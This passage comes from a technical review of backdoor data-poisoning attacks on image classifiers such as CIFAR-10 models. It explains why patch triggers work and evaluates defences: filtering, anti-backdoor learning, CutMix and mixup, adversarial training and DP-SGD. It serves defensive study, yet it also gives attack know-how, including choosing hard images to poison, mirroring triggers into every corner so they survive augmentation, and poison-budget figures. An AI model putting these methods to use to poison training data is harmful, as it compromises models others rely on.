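If this account is right, correctly labelled images should also install a backdoor when they are hard for the model to classify. *Wicked Oddities* tested this by changing which images receive the patch. The researchers used a network pretrained on other data to measure how far each target-class image's representation lay from those of its nearest neighbours in the class, then patched the most isolated images. The success rate rose from 31% to 90% with 250 patched images, and from 78% to 99% with 1,000. The patch, the labels and the number of poisoned samples did not change, so the difficulty of the images is the likely cause.

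Other measures of difficulty support the same conclusion. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who chose images by their loss, their gradient size, or how often a model learned and then forgot them. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, apply the same reasoning to text classifiers.

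*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* made the images harder to classify before adding the patch. The researchers changed each image slightly in the direction that most increased a separately trained classifier's loss, keeping the change small enough that a person would still accept the label. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes.

They also tried adding random noise to the images before pasting the patch. A little noise made the attack stronger, but a lot made it ineffective, even though a very noisy image is hard to classify. The logistic example suggests why. Heavy noise removes the content, so *c* is near 0 and the patched images already reach a logit of +4 when *w* is 4. A *w* of 4 is not enough to outweigh the content of a clear picture of a cat. The poisoned images must therefore be hard to classify but still contain content for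 the trigger to overcome.

The loss curves from the same paper show more directly what the model has learned. The researchers poisoned 300 images of cars with the method that increases a classifier's loss, then recorded their loss throughout training, with and without the patch. The loss with the patch was similar to that of clean images, and often much lower, but without the patch it stayed high until the end of training. The curves for the other nine classes looked similar.

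The high loss without the patch in these curves shows that the model depends on the patch and has neither memorised each picture nor learned to classify the pictures by their content. A model that had done either would still give the right label without the patch. The curves cover only altered, correctly labelled images. Mislabelled images should behave the same way, since a model would have no basis for labelling a cat without its patch "truck" unless it had memorised that picture.

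### Triggers are learned early

Another explanation is that the trigger is easier to learn than the ordinary classes. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average training loss. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. For six of the attacks, including the basic patch, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two passes. It also fell faster for attacks with higher success rates and for larger poison budgets.

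*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) attributes the speed to the unchanging trigger. The gradients of different poisoned samples all contain the same push towards the trigger. These pushes add up across a batch, which is why the total push in the logistic example grows in proportion to the number of patched images. Ordinary images of trucks differ from one another, so their gradients are less similar.

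Networks don't always learn backdoored samples faster than clean ones, and several of the exceptions involve the patch attack itself. Wu and colleagues found cases in which the loss on patched samples was no lower than on clean ones. According to Li and colleagues, Shen and Sanghavi reported in 2019 that networks were more accurate on clean samples early in training, but tested only simple patch attacks. That limitation doesn't settle the disagreement, because Li and colleagues' own patch was among the triggers their network learned fastest.

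The poison budget may partly explain the disagreement. Once a model can recognise trucks and cats, a mislabelled patched cat starts with a loss of about 4.02 in the logistic example, compared with 0.018 for a clean truck. Its loss falls below the clean truck's only when *w* exceeds 8, which takes longer with fewer patched images. Whether poisoned samples have the lower loss "early in training" would then depend on how many there are and when the loss is measured.

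*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) found that the rapid drop in loss on poisoned samples appeared only with a single target label. The effect faded as the attacker used more labels, and with ten, the loss was higher on poisoned samples than on clean ones. This is probably because the trigger alone no longer determines the label, so the model must also use the rest of the image.

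Correct labels weaken the attack because using the patch reduces the model's loss less on a truck than on a cat mislabelled "truck". Early learning does not explain this difference, since the patch is equally simple and constant on both and always comes with the label "truck". Fast learning is better understood as a result of the large, shared gradient from mislabelled samples than as a separate cause of the attack's strength.

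### The trigger as the strongest feature

The assumption behind the filter of Khaddaj and colleagues, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, might also explain why the attack works. Formally, let *g(k)* be the model's average margin on images with a given feature when the training set contains exactly *k* other images with that feature. The margin is the score of the given label minus the highest score of any other label. The strength of the feature at *k* is the gain from one more example:

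$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

They justify the assumption by the attack's success. A model trained without poisoned samples does badly on them, so *g(0)* is low. A model trained on all *p* of them does well, so *g(p)* is high. Somewhere between 0 and *p*, adding one more poisoned sample must therefore raise *g* by at least (*g(p)* − *g(0)*)/*p*.

The argument does not establish where that happens. Khaddaj and colleagues measured strength with models trained on random halves of the data, so they needed the gain to be large at about *p*/2. The curve was already flat there in the experiment where the assumption failed.

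To test the assumption, they estimated the trigger's strength for each training image and checked whether the estimates were higher for poisoned images than for clean ones. A score of 100% means every poisoned image ranks above every clean one, and 50% is chance. Seven of their eight experiments scored at least 97%, and the one with the flat curve scored 61%.

Two of the high scores came from ordinary patches on correctly labelled images, and those attacks had success rates of only 26% and 51%. A trigger can therefore pass the test for the strongest feature even when the attack fails about half the time or more. The justification is also weaker for correctly labelled images. A model trained without poisoned samples already classifies a patched truck as a truck, so *g(0)* is high and has little room to increase. The assumption is useful for building a detector, but as an explanation it comes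 close to restating that the attack works.

Separate evidence suggests that a visible patch becomes an unusually strong feature. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) trained ordinary models on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, then tried to change their predictions on the training images by altering each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. This worked easily on clean images. It also worked on images poisoned by two subtler mismatched-label attacks, one that blends a pattern into the whole image and one that warps it. Patched images, however, mostly kept the target label.

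When the researchers reduced the budget to 1%, the subtler attacks succeeded less often, but the patch attack's success rate stayed at 100%. All of these attacks use wrong labels, so wrong labels alone cannot explain the patch's strength, and its clear, fixed pattern also contributes.

### Spare capacity

A model can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy only if it has room for an extra rule. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) makes this idea precise for problems with two labels. It defines memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a model can label in any combination while still agreeing with the correct classifier on practically all ordinary data. For patch backdoors, the unusual inputs are images with a patch.

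They prove that a successful backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least one for the patches the attacker can use. If it is zero, no attack can meet their conditions for success. With a capacity of *k*, an attacker can install *k* backdoors with different triggers at the same time.

Suppose a linear classifier takes inputs of *d* numbers, but the ordinary data vary in only *s* independent directions. The classifier's weights in the other *d − s* directions have no effect on ordinary inputs, so the capacity is at least *d − s*, and an attacker can use any of these directions as a trigger. The logistic example has this form, because *w* makes no difference to images without the patch. If *d* is large enough compared with *s*, even a random direction works with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data. Manoj and Blum also give a case in which the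 ordinary data fill the whole space that a linear classifier has to divide, so the capacity is zero and no backdoor is possible.

The theory also explains why a tiny share of poisoned samples can be enough. The number that guarantees success is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and VC(ℋ), the VC dimension, measures how complicated the available classifiers are. The size of the clean dataset does not appear. An attacker who has enough poisoned samples for a small dataset also has enough for a large one, where they make up a smaller share.

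The formula greatly overestimates how many images real networks need to learn the patch. Networks that can memorise tens of thousands of random labels have a very large VC dimension, so the formula gives a number far above the 75 images that worked on CIFAR-10. The theory also does not explain why training finds the shared patch when a network with that much capacity could memorise 75 mislabelled cats one by one. Training finds the patch because the gradients from those images add up.

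Manoj and Blum's framework covers only mislabelled samples, but it shows why the label matters. They consider a learner that picks any classifier with no errors on the training data. If the poisoned samples have wrong labels, the correct classifier gets them wrong, so the learner has to pick a different one, which uses some of the model's spare capacity. If the labels are right, the model has the same spare capacity but doesn't have to use it, because the correct classifier makes no errors on the poisoned data and the learner may pick that.

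There is less experimental evidence on capacity. Koffas and colleagues found that the smaller of their two networks was less vulnerable and attributed this to its lower capacity. The difference appeared mainly with few poisoned samples and small patches. With 300 mislabelled images, the attack's success rate was 100% on both networks. The two networks also differ in design as well as size.

### How filters exploit fast learning

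Fast learning also gives a defender a way to find the poisoned samples, which is why Anti-Backdoor Learning counts as a filtering defence. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it had four steps:

1. Train for 20 passes with a modified loss. Whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train for 60 more passes on the full dataset to restore clean accuracy.
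4. Train for 20 final passes that lower the loss on most of the data but raise it on the examples set aside.

The loss limit in the first step is essential. With 10% of CIFAR-10 patched and no limit, only 26% of the examples set aside were poisoned, while a random choice would give 10%. By the twentieth pass, the model had learned many clean images just as well as the patched ones. With the limit, all of the examples set aside were poisoned, because the model learned the trigger so quickly that the loss on patched images fell despite the limit.

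The last step, raising the loss on the 1% of examples set aside, is also necessary. Deleting those examples and training a new model left the attack's success rate at 100%, because nine tenths of the poisoned samples were still in the data. Raising the loss on the same examples cut the rate to 3.0%. Clean accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 85.4% for the undefended model. The examples set aside all carry the same trigger, so the model can unlearn it from a small sample.

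Later training methods refine the search for poisoned samples. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several, including one that repeatedly divides the data into clean and poisoned pools and one that gradually reduces the number of clean images it isolates by mistake. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) deliberately strengthens the backdoor. It trains on the half of the data with the lowest loss while unlearning the other half, and repeats the division until the model is backdoored strongly enough to identify the poisoned samples. It then removes those samples and trains a new model on the rest. Zhao and Wressnegger similarly use the resistance of patched images to small changes, removing the training images whose predictions they could not change.

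Manoj and Blum prove a more general connection between robust training and filtering. They assume that the defender knows which patches are possible and can train a model against the worst of them, and that the poisoned share of the data is small enough. Under these assumptions, any method that learns a model resistant to those patches can be turned into a method for filtering the training data, and vice versa. Mislabelled images illustrate the first direction. If a model trained without inspection still classifies the patched cat as a cat, the defender can compare that answer with the label "truck" and flag the image as suspect.

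## Augmentation and adversarial training against the patch

A defender who does not search the training data can change the images before the model learns from them. Data augmentation changes them at random, for example by shifting an image, covering part of it or mixing it with another. Adversarial training makes the change that raises the model's loss most. Both methods leave the poisoned samples in the training set, so they work only if the changes keep the model from linking the patch to the target label.

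The best-known results come from experiments with correctly labelled patched images. Augmentation works well against these attacks but poorly when the patched images are mislabelled. Some forms of adversarial training stop both kinds of attack but considerably reduce accuracy.

### What mixup, cutout and CutMix do to a patched image

Practitioners use mixup, cutout and CutMix mainly to make image classifiers more accurate. Let $(x_i,y_i)$ and $(x_j,y_j)$ be two training examples, with each label written as a list of class shares, so that "truck" means 100% truck. Let λ be a random number between 0 and 1, let *M* be a mask that is 0 inside a randomly placed box and 1 elsewhere, and let ⊙ mean pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

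$$\text{mixup:}\quad \tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

$$\text{cutout:}\quad \tilde x=M\odot x_i,\qquad \tilde y=y_i$$

$$\text{CutMix:}\quad \tilde x=M\odot x_i+(1-M)\odot x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Mixup blends two whole images, cutout blacks out a box, and CutMix fills the box with the same region of another image. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested all three as defences in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. In their version of CutMix, the box covers a share 1 − λ of the image unless it runs over the edge, with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

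Suppose λ is 0.7, $x_i$ is a patched cat labelled "truck" and $x_j$ is a clean dog. Mixup fades the patch to 70% of its strength and labels the blend 70% truck and 30% dog. The patch still predicts the target label because both are weakened by the same factor.

Cutout's box may cover the patch, which turns the poisoned image into an ordinary labelling error, such as a cat labelled "truck" with no trigger. If the box misses the patch, the trigger and target label are unchanged.

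CutMix pastes a piece of the dog on the cat, and the label becomes 70% truck and 30% dog wherever the piece lands. If the piece covers the patch, the trigger disappears. Otherwise, the patch keeps its full strength. CutMix can also paste a piece of the patched cat on the dog, and that piece may contain the whole patch. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) objects to a variant of CutMix because direct pasting can bring complete triggers into clean images. However, the effect on the backdoor depends on the label. If the pasted piece is small, the dog's label is still mostly "dog", which should weaken the link between the patch and "truck".

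CutMix usually leaves at least part of the patch visible. For a 4-by-4 patch in the corner of a 32-by-32 image, the pasted box covers the whole patch about one time in eight and leaves it untouched almost four times in five. It covers a patch in the middle of the image about a third of the time. Most of any protection CutMix gives must therefore come from the mixed labels and from the rest of the image.

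### Mixed labels in the logistic example

The logistic example from the previous section shows why mixed labels help against one kind of attack and not the other. If the label gives "truck" a share *q*, the push on the trigger weight *w* becomes

$$q-\sigma(c+w)$$

and stops when the model's probability for "truck" equals *q*.

A correctly labelled truck image with the patch might have a piece of a dog image pasted on it and a label of 70% truck. A model that can recognise trucks and dogs may already give "truck" a probability of about 0.7 from the picture's content alone. The push is then zero, so training on this image does not teach the model to use the patch.

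For the patched cat, however, neither the cat nor the piece of dog looks like a truck, so *c* is still −4 and the first push is 0.7 − 0.018 = 0.68. The weight rises until −4 + *w* = log(0.7/0.3), which gives *w* = 4.85. A test cat with the trigger then has a 70% probability of "truck", and the attack succeeds. In this two-class example, CutMix stops the attack only if the target label's share averages less than half in images that contain the patch.

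Mixup can even give the trigger a larger weight. Because the patch appears at 70% strength in training, the model has to reach −4 + 0.7*w* = 0.85, so *w* is 6.9. At test time the attacker pastes the patch at full strength, so the probability for "truck" is 95%.

These figures assume that λ and *c* are fixed, but both vary in a real network. Experiments can still test the example's prediction that mixing images should work much better against consistent labels than against mismatched ones.

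### Results for correctly labelled patches

In a 2020 paper, Borgnia and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 after adding 4-by-4 patches to either a tenth or all of the images in one target class. They then counted how often the patch made the model assign the target label to images of one other class, and averaged the results over four runs.

The extended version, *DP-InstaHide*, averages twenty runs with different pairs of classes. Borgnia and colleagues made each patch from random binary pixels and put it at a random place in each training image. When a tenth of the class was patched, they also tried two filters on the data. Filtering makes no sense when the whole class is patched, because no clean images of that class are left.

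| Defence | 2020, 10% of class | 2020, whole class | 2021, 10% of class | 2021, whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 100% | 45.6% | 98.3% |
| Mixup | 42% | 100% | 23.9% | 99.8% |
| CutMix | 23% | 36% | 7.0% | 14.1% |
| Spectral signatures | – | – | 48.3% | – |
| Activation clustering | – | – | 44.0% | – |

The two papers rank the defences in the same order, although CutMix looks better in the later one. Four runs are few for a measurement that depends on which classes the researchers happen to pair, so the 2021 figures deserve more weight.

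With the whole class patched, CutMix raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 94.2%, while mixup barely changed it, at 85.3%. These figures also help to explain the success rates. Mixup does not help the model learn what an unpatched truck looks like, because every blend that contains a truck also contains the patch at the same strength. CutMix often produces pieces of truck without the patch, which the model has to recognise by their content. Borgnia and colleagues give much the same explanation.

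Neither filter helped much, even though only a tenth of the class was poisoned. This was probably because the network had learned the trigger poorly; without a defence, the attack worked less than half the time.

CutMix also did well against two more elaborate consistent-label attacks. It reduced the hidden-trigger attack from 60% to 10% and the attack from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* from 65% to 15%. Mixup left them at 20% and 25%, and neither filter brought either attack below 45%.

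The order changed for Witches' Brew, the attack that uses no patch. CutMix lowered its success rate from 90% to 75%, while mixup lowered it to 45%. Borgnia and colleagues then made the attack adaptive by preparing the poisons with a model trained under the same augmentation as the victim's. The success rate rose to 72.7% under mixup and was 60% under CutMix. They did not try an adaptive version of the patch attack. *DP-InstaHide* also proves a privacy guarantee for mixup with random noise added to the images, but the patch experiments added no noise, so the guarantee does not cover them.

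Similar evidence comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) applied a version of CutMix to datasets with 0.5% and 1% of the images poisoned. The augmentation lowered the attack success rate and gave better accuracy than PatchSearch, a filter for this setting. Combining the augmentation with a filter worked better still.

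### Training on artificial poisons

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues' method trains the model on attacks that the defender creates. It needs no clean data and works on one small batch of images at a time:

1. Draw a batch and split it at random into a "poison" group and a "target" group. In most experiments, each image has a 75% chance of going to the poison group.
2. Choose wrong labels for the target group.
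3. Run a poisoning attack against the current model. The attack changes the poison group so that training on it would push the model towards the wrong labels.
4. Put the two groups back together with the labels they had in the training set.
5. Update the model on this batch, and repeat until training ends.

The wrong labels are used only to create the attack. In step 5, the model learns to give the target images their original labels even though the batch contains images designed to prevent this. To save time, Geiping and colleagues ran the attack for five steps per batch, compared with the roughly 250 a real attacker using the same method would take. Training still took over four hours instead of sixteen minutes.

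This worked well against faint poisons. When the researchers trained a network from scratch, it reduced the success rate of Witches' Brew from 90% to 0% across twenty trials, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3%.

#### Why a bound on small changes does not cover a patch

The defender has to decide in advance which changes the artificial attacks may make. For faint poisons, Geiping and colleagues limited the change to each colour value:

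$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

Here δ is the difference between the altered image and the original. The attacks set ε to 16/255 of the full range, so they could change every pixel, but only slightly.

A 4-by-4 patch changes only 16 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, but it can turn a black pixel white, a change almost sixteen times as large as the bound allows. A model may therefore be trained on every kind of faint change without being trained on anything like a patch.

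The defender could allow large changes to a small rectangle instead, but the most harmful patch is then hard to find because small adjustments to pixel values cannot search over its position and shape. Geiping and colleagues mostly drew patches at random. They pasted each one on images from a random pair of classes and kept the original labels. Since the same patch then appears with two different labels, it predicts neither of them well.

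They tried four variants:

- **Noise patches** were rectangles of random pixels with sides of 3 to 12 pixels, placed at random.
- **Large noise patches** had sides of 8 to 28 pixels.
- **Optimised patches** started at a random place, and the defender then adjusted their content to make the attack stronger.
- **Image patches** were 16-by-16 pieces of other images in the batch, with the labels mixed to match. This variant is the same as CutMix.

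Cutout and mixup fit the same scheme. Cutout corresponds to pasting a plain grey patch, and mixup corresponds to defending against an attack that faintly overlays one image on another.

#### The patch results

The researchers pasted a 4-by-4 patch in the lower right corner of 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They tested two patches, a noisy checkerboard and a shrunken Firefox logo. They averaged the results over twenty trials, each with 1,000 triggered test images. The table gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy.

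| Defence | Noise trigger | Logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89% / 91.77% | 79.68% / 91.67% |
| Spectral signatures | 68.62% / 77.31% | 83.93% / 77.42% |
| Deep k-NN | 73.34% / 91.27% | 76.96% / 90.97% |
| Activation clustering | 79.72% / 81.06% | 86.84% / 80.43% |
| DP-SGD | 50.24% / 69.33% | 94.40% / 69.24% |
| Noise patches | 29.77% / 92.00% | 66.06% / 91.88% |
| Large noise patches | 33.87% / 88.91% | 54.45% / 89.02% |
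| Optimised patches | 62.70% / 91.77% | 79.86% / 92.01% |
| Image patches (CutMix) | 25.80% / 91.41% | 25.62% / 91.15% |

Image patches were the only variant that worked against both triggers. They reduced the logo's success rate from 79.68% to 25.62% and lowered accuracy by half a point. This was the best result, but about one triggered image in four still received the target label. Training on noise made the model resistant to noise but helped much less with the logo, which is a problem in practice because a defender does not know what the trigger looks like. Optimising the patches took about six hours per model and helped little, perhaps because the optimisation changed their content but not their position or shape.

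This experiment was especially hard for the filters, so their poor results in the table don't show that they are useless in general. All 2,500 poisoned images came from the target class and made up half of it. At that share, poisoned and clean images can have equal spectral scores, as in the earlier worked example.

The same arithmetic may explain the loss of accuracy. Geiping and colleagues gave spectral signatures the true number of poisoned images. If they removed 1.5 times that number from each class, as the algorithm prescribes, they discarded 3,750 of its 5,000 images. Half of the 1,250 images left in the target class could still be poisoned.

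Activation clustering has a related problem, because it compares the sizes of the groups within a class, and a class that splits into two equal groups looks clean. Deep k-NN, a filter that compares an image's label with those of its nearest neighbours in the representation, can detect little when a patched truck lies among other trucks. The comparison is therefore good evidence that CutMix weakens this attack, but poor evidence that CutMix is better than filtering in general.

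The DP-SGD row also needs careful interpretation, because Geiping and colleagues changed the method. DP-SGD limits each example's effect on the model during training and adds noise. They instead limited the gradient of each whole batch, which does not restrict a single poisoned image in the same way. Their version lowered the noise trigger's success rate by about twenty points, raised the logo trigger's by about fifteen, and reduced clean accuracy by over twenty.

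### Crops, flips and the position of the trigger

Ordinary training pipelines already shift and mirror images, which can be enough to stop a weak patch attack. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* tested this against its own attack, which makes correctly labelled images harder to classify before adding the patch. Random crops of two pixels and left-right flips made a patch in one corner essentially ineffective.

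The attacker can avoid the problem by putting a copy of the pattern in each corner, mirrored so that a flip leaves the trigger unchanged. With this trigger, crops and flips made the attack stronger. The researchers suggest that augmentation makes the images harder to learn, so the model relies more on the patch.

A pattern placed in only one corner is fragile. If a crop shifts the image by up to two pixels in each direction, with every shift equally likely, a 3-by-3 pattern in the corner stays whole in 9 of 25 cases. A flip then moves it to the other side half the time. With a copy in each of the four corners, at least one copy stays whole under every shift.

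*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) points out that transforming a whole test image moves the trigger and changes its appearance, which may keep it from activating the backdoor.

However, crops and flips do not reliably stop a trigger in one corner. Geiping and colleagues used both in all their patch experiments, and their corner patches still succeeded on 70% to 80% of triggered images. They used 2,500 poisoned images, far more than the few hundred that usually sufficed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. A result obtained with one corner and few poisoned images may therefore show only that the researchers chose a fragile trigger.

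### The same defences against mislabelled patches

All the patch experiments so far in this section kept the original labels, so they do not show what happens when the attacker adds the patch to an image of a cat and labels it a truck.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Gao, Wu and colleagues directly compared BadNets patch attacks using consistent and mismatched labels, on CIFAR-10 models trained with mixup and with CutMix. Both augmentations weakened the consistent-label attack, but the researchers call the results against mismatched labels "far from satisfactory". These results agree with the logistic example.

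Recent surveys do not make this difference clear. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites Borgnia and colleagues (2021) for the claim that mixup and CutMix help dilute triggers. It adds that most training-time defences remain largely ineffective against consistent-label or stealthy attacks, because the poisoned samples look normal to anomaly detectors. That warning applies to defences that depend on detection, whereas mixup and CutMix perform worst against the attack that is easiest to detect.

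Augmentation can be more useful when the training images are clean. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, took a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor and trained it further on a trusted 5% of the data, using crops, flips and cutout. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 17.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.7% to 81.2%. The researchers suggest that the black edges produced by shifting an image resemble the black-and-white trigger, so the model unlearns the trigger by training on similar patterns with correct labels. This result does not show that the same augmentations would have prevented the backdoor during the original training.

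### Adversarial training with small pixel changes

Adversarial training looks for model settings that work even on the most harmful permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{x'\in B(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y_i\big)$$

*B(x)* is the set of permitted versions of the image *x*, usually every image whose colour values all lie within ε of the original's. Researchers developed adversarial training to protect models from attackers who alter images at test time, but it might also make a model ignore a patch.

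Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), found that adversarial training can make a backdoor attack more successful. They patched 5% of the training data, using only images of the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. Adversarial training raised the attack success rate from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. Moving the trigger to a random corner of each CIFAR-10 image cut the success rate to 31.4% under ordinary training, but only to 95.1% under adversarial training.

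Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches the model to rely on features that survive small changes. A high-contrast patch survives them more easily than many of a truck's subtle features do. In the logistic example, the training lowers *c* for a patched truck, so the patch helps the model more.

Adversarial training also made two classic filters ineffective in their tests. With 5%, 1% and 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, one filter had detection rates of 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2%, and the other had similar rates. Poisoned images made up 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class, so both filters did about as well as guessing.

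The size of the changes allowed in adversarial training also matters. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with patches on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the attack's success rate was still 100% with a limit of 12/255. At 16/255 it dropped close to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

Manoj and Blum had better results on MNIST, with an X-shaped trigger and "0" as the target label. Ordinary training gave a backdoor success rate of 100% at every poison budget they tried, and adversarial training kept it at 5% or less. The adversarially trained models also made more errors on the training set as the number of poisoned samples grew, which suggests that they did not fit the wrong labels. This agrees with the paper's theory, which assumes that the defender trains against the patches the attacker can use. Whether the usual bound covers those patches depends on the trigger's strength,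 so the MNIST result does not contradict the failures on CIFAR-10.

### Adversarial training that moves pixels

Gao and colleagues had more success when they moved the pixels. Spatial adversarial training bends or shifts each image slightly, in whatever way raises the loss most. When a patched cat is labelled "truck", the patch is the main reason the model predicts "truck", so the loss rises most when the distortion spoils the patch. Moving pixels can spoil a black-and-white pattern that would survive a small change in brightness.

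The initial experiments used consistent labels and patched 0.5% of CIFAR-10. Spatial training reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 3.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 84.2%. Random distortions that lowered clean accuracy by about as much left the success rate at 45.0%. Choosing the worst distortion is therefore much more effective than choosing one at random, though it takes extra computation at every step.

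Spatial training did not stop a trigger that covers the whole image. When the attacker blended a faint Hello Kitty picture into the poisoned images, the attack still succeeded around 80% of the time. Ordinary adversarial training worked well against that trigger but badly against the patch. Since a defender does not know which kind of trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined the two methods into composite adversarial training.

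In a 2022 preprint of the same paper, Gao, Wu and colleagues report the combined method's results against mislabelled patches. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, and also tried DP-SGD. The table gives the attack success rate and then clean accuracy.

| Trigger | No defence | DP-SGD | Composite adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 checkerboard | 100.00% / 94.68% | 99.90% / 71.40% | 2.60% / 81.28% |
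| 2-by-2 checkerboard | 100.00% / 94.35% | 99.69% / 71.70% | 1.83% / 81.51% |
| 2-by-2 random pattern | 98.54% / 94.68% | 4.13% / 71.14% | 1.40% / 82.01% |

Composite training stopped all three mislabelled patches without clean data or a guess about which images were poisoned. It lowered accuracy by about 13 points on CIFAR-10 and about 20 on CIFAR-100, where it cut the 3-by-3 patch's success rate from 99.7% to 1.6%. In the journal version, the researchers recovered one or two points of accuracy by making the distortion partly random. CutMix, by contrast, slightly improves accuracy on clean images. A developer who looked only at consistent-label results would probably choose CutMix and remain exposed to the simpler attack.

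DP-SGD failed against both checkerboards but stopped the random pattern, even though the 2-by-2 triggers were the same size. Testing only one trigger would have made DP-SGD look either weaker or stronger than it is. The checkerboard results also show that crops and flips offer little protection against mislabelled patches, because the undefended models were trained with both augmentations and the attack still succeeded every time.

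The protection weakens as the attacker poisons more images. When the poisoned images had mismatched labels, spatial training with a larger distortion worked at most of the poison budgets that Gao and colleagues tried, but not at 10%. Composite training greatly lowered the attack's success rate at 5% and 10% but did not remove the backdoor. The researchers consider such budgets unrealistic because an attacker can rarely tamper with so much of a dataset. That may be true of data collected from many sources, but a single supplier could provide a tenth of a smaller dataset.

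They also tried an adaptive attack, which optimised small changes to correctly labelled images to get past the defence. It succeeded on less than 3% of triggered images, but the same method was already weak against ordinary training, where it reached at most 48.7%. They tested it against adversarial training with small pixel changes, but not against the spatial or composite versions. No one in these experiments optimised a mislabelled patch to survive the distortions, for example by choosing a pattern that looks much the same after its pixels move.

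## Limiting the influence of each example or participant

Augmentation and adversarial training change the images. A defender can instead limit how much any one image can change the model. The limit applies to every example, so the defender does not need to know which ones are poisoned. An attacker can respond by poisoning more examples, so the value of the defence depends on how many the attack then needs.

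### Clipping and noise

Differentially private training was designed for privacy. It makes it hard to tell from a finished model whether a particular record was in the training data. The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, changes each step of ordinary training:

1. Draw a batch of *B* examples and compute the gradient of the loss for each one separately.
2. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a limit *C* keeps its direction but shrinks to length *C*.
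3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise.
4. Divide by *B* and update the model.

If $g_i$ is the gradient of example *i*, the model moves along

$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

where σ, the noise multiplier, sets the amount of noise.

Clipping reduces the advantage of a wrong label. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) explains that a standard poisoning attack tries to make the loss as steep as possible, because doubling the steepness halves the number of poisoned samples needed. This relationship no longer holds with clipping. On Fashion-MNIST, clipping considerably weakened a basic backdoor attack even without noise, so the researchers designed another attack that takes clipping into account.

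In the logistic example, a patched cat labelled "truck" at first pushes the trigger weight *w* with a strength of 0.98. If the defender caps every push at 0.1, 75 such images push with a total strength of 7.5 instead of 74, and *w* takes about eight times as long to reach 4, where the attack begins to work. It still reaches 4 because all 75 images push in the same direction and no clean image pushes back. Noise moves *w* up and down at random, but this movement grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while the movement from the steady push grows in proportion to the number of steps. Clipping and noise therefore make the attack slower and harder, but enough poisoned samples can overcome both.

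### The group bound

Differential privacy also gives a guarantee. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in one example. In the definition that Borgnia and colleagues use, *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *U* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in U]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in U]+\delta$$

For a backdoor, *U* could be the set of models that give the target label to triggered images. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, one poisoned sample can make training at most *e* (about 2.7) times as likely to produce a model in *U*.

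With *k* poisoned samples, the factor grows from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose ε is 1 and training on clean data would produce a backdoored model once in a million runs. Ten poisoned samples could raise that probability to at most 2.2%. With fourteen, the bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. For the 75 images that install a patch backdoor under ordinary training, still with ε at 1, the factor is about 4 × 10³². Keeping it below 2 would require an ε of about 0.009, whereas experiments on patch backdoors typically use values around 1.

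Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, state the bound in terms of the attacker's expected loss *J*, which the attacker wants to make small:

$$J(D_{\text{poisoned}})\;\ge\;e^{-k\varepsilon}\,J(D_{\text{clean}})$$

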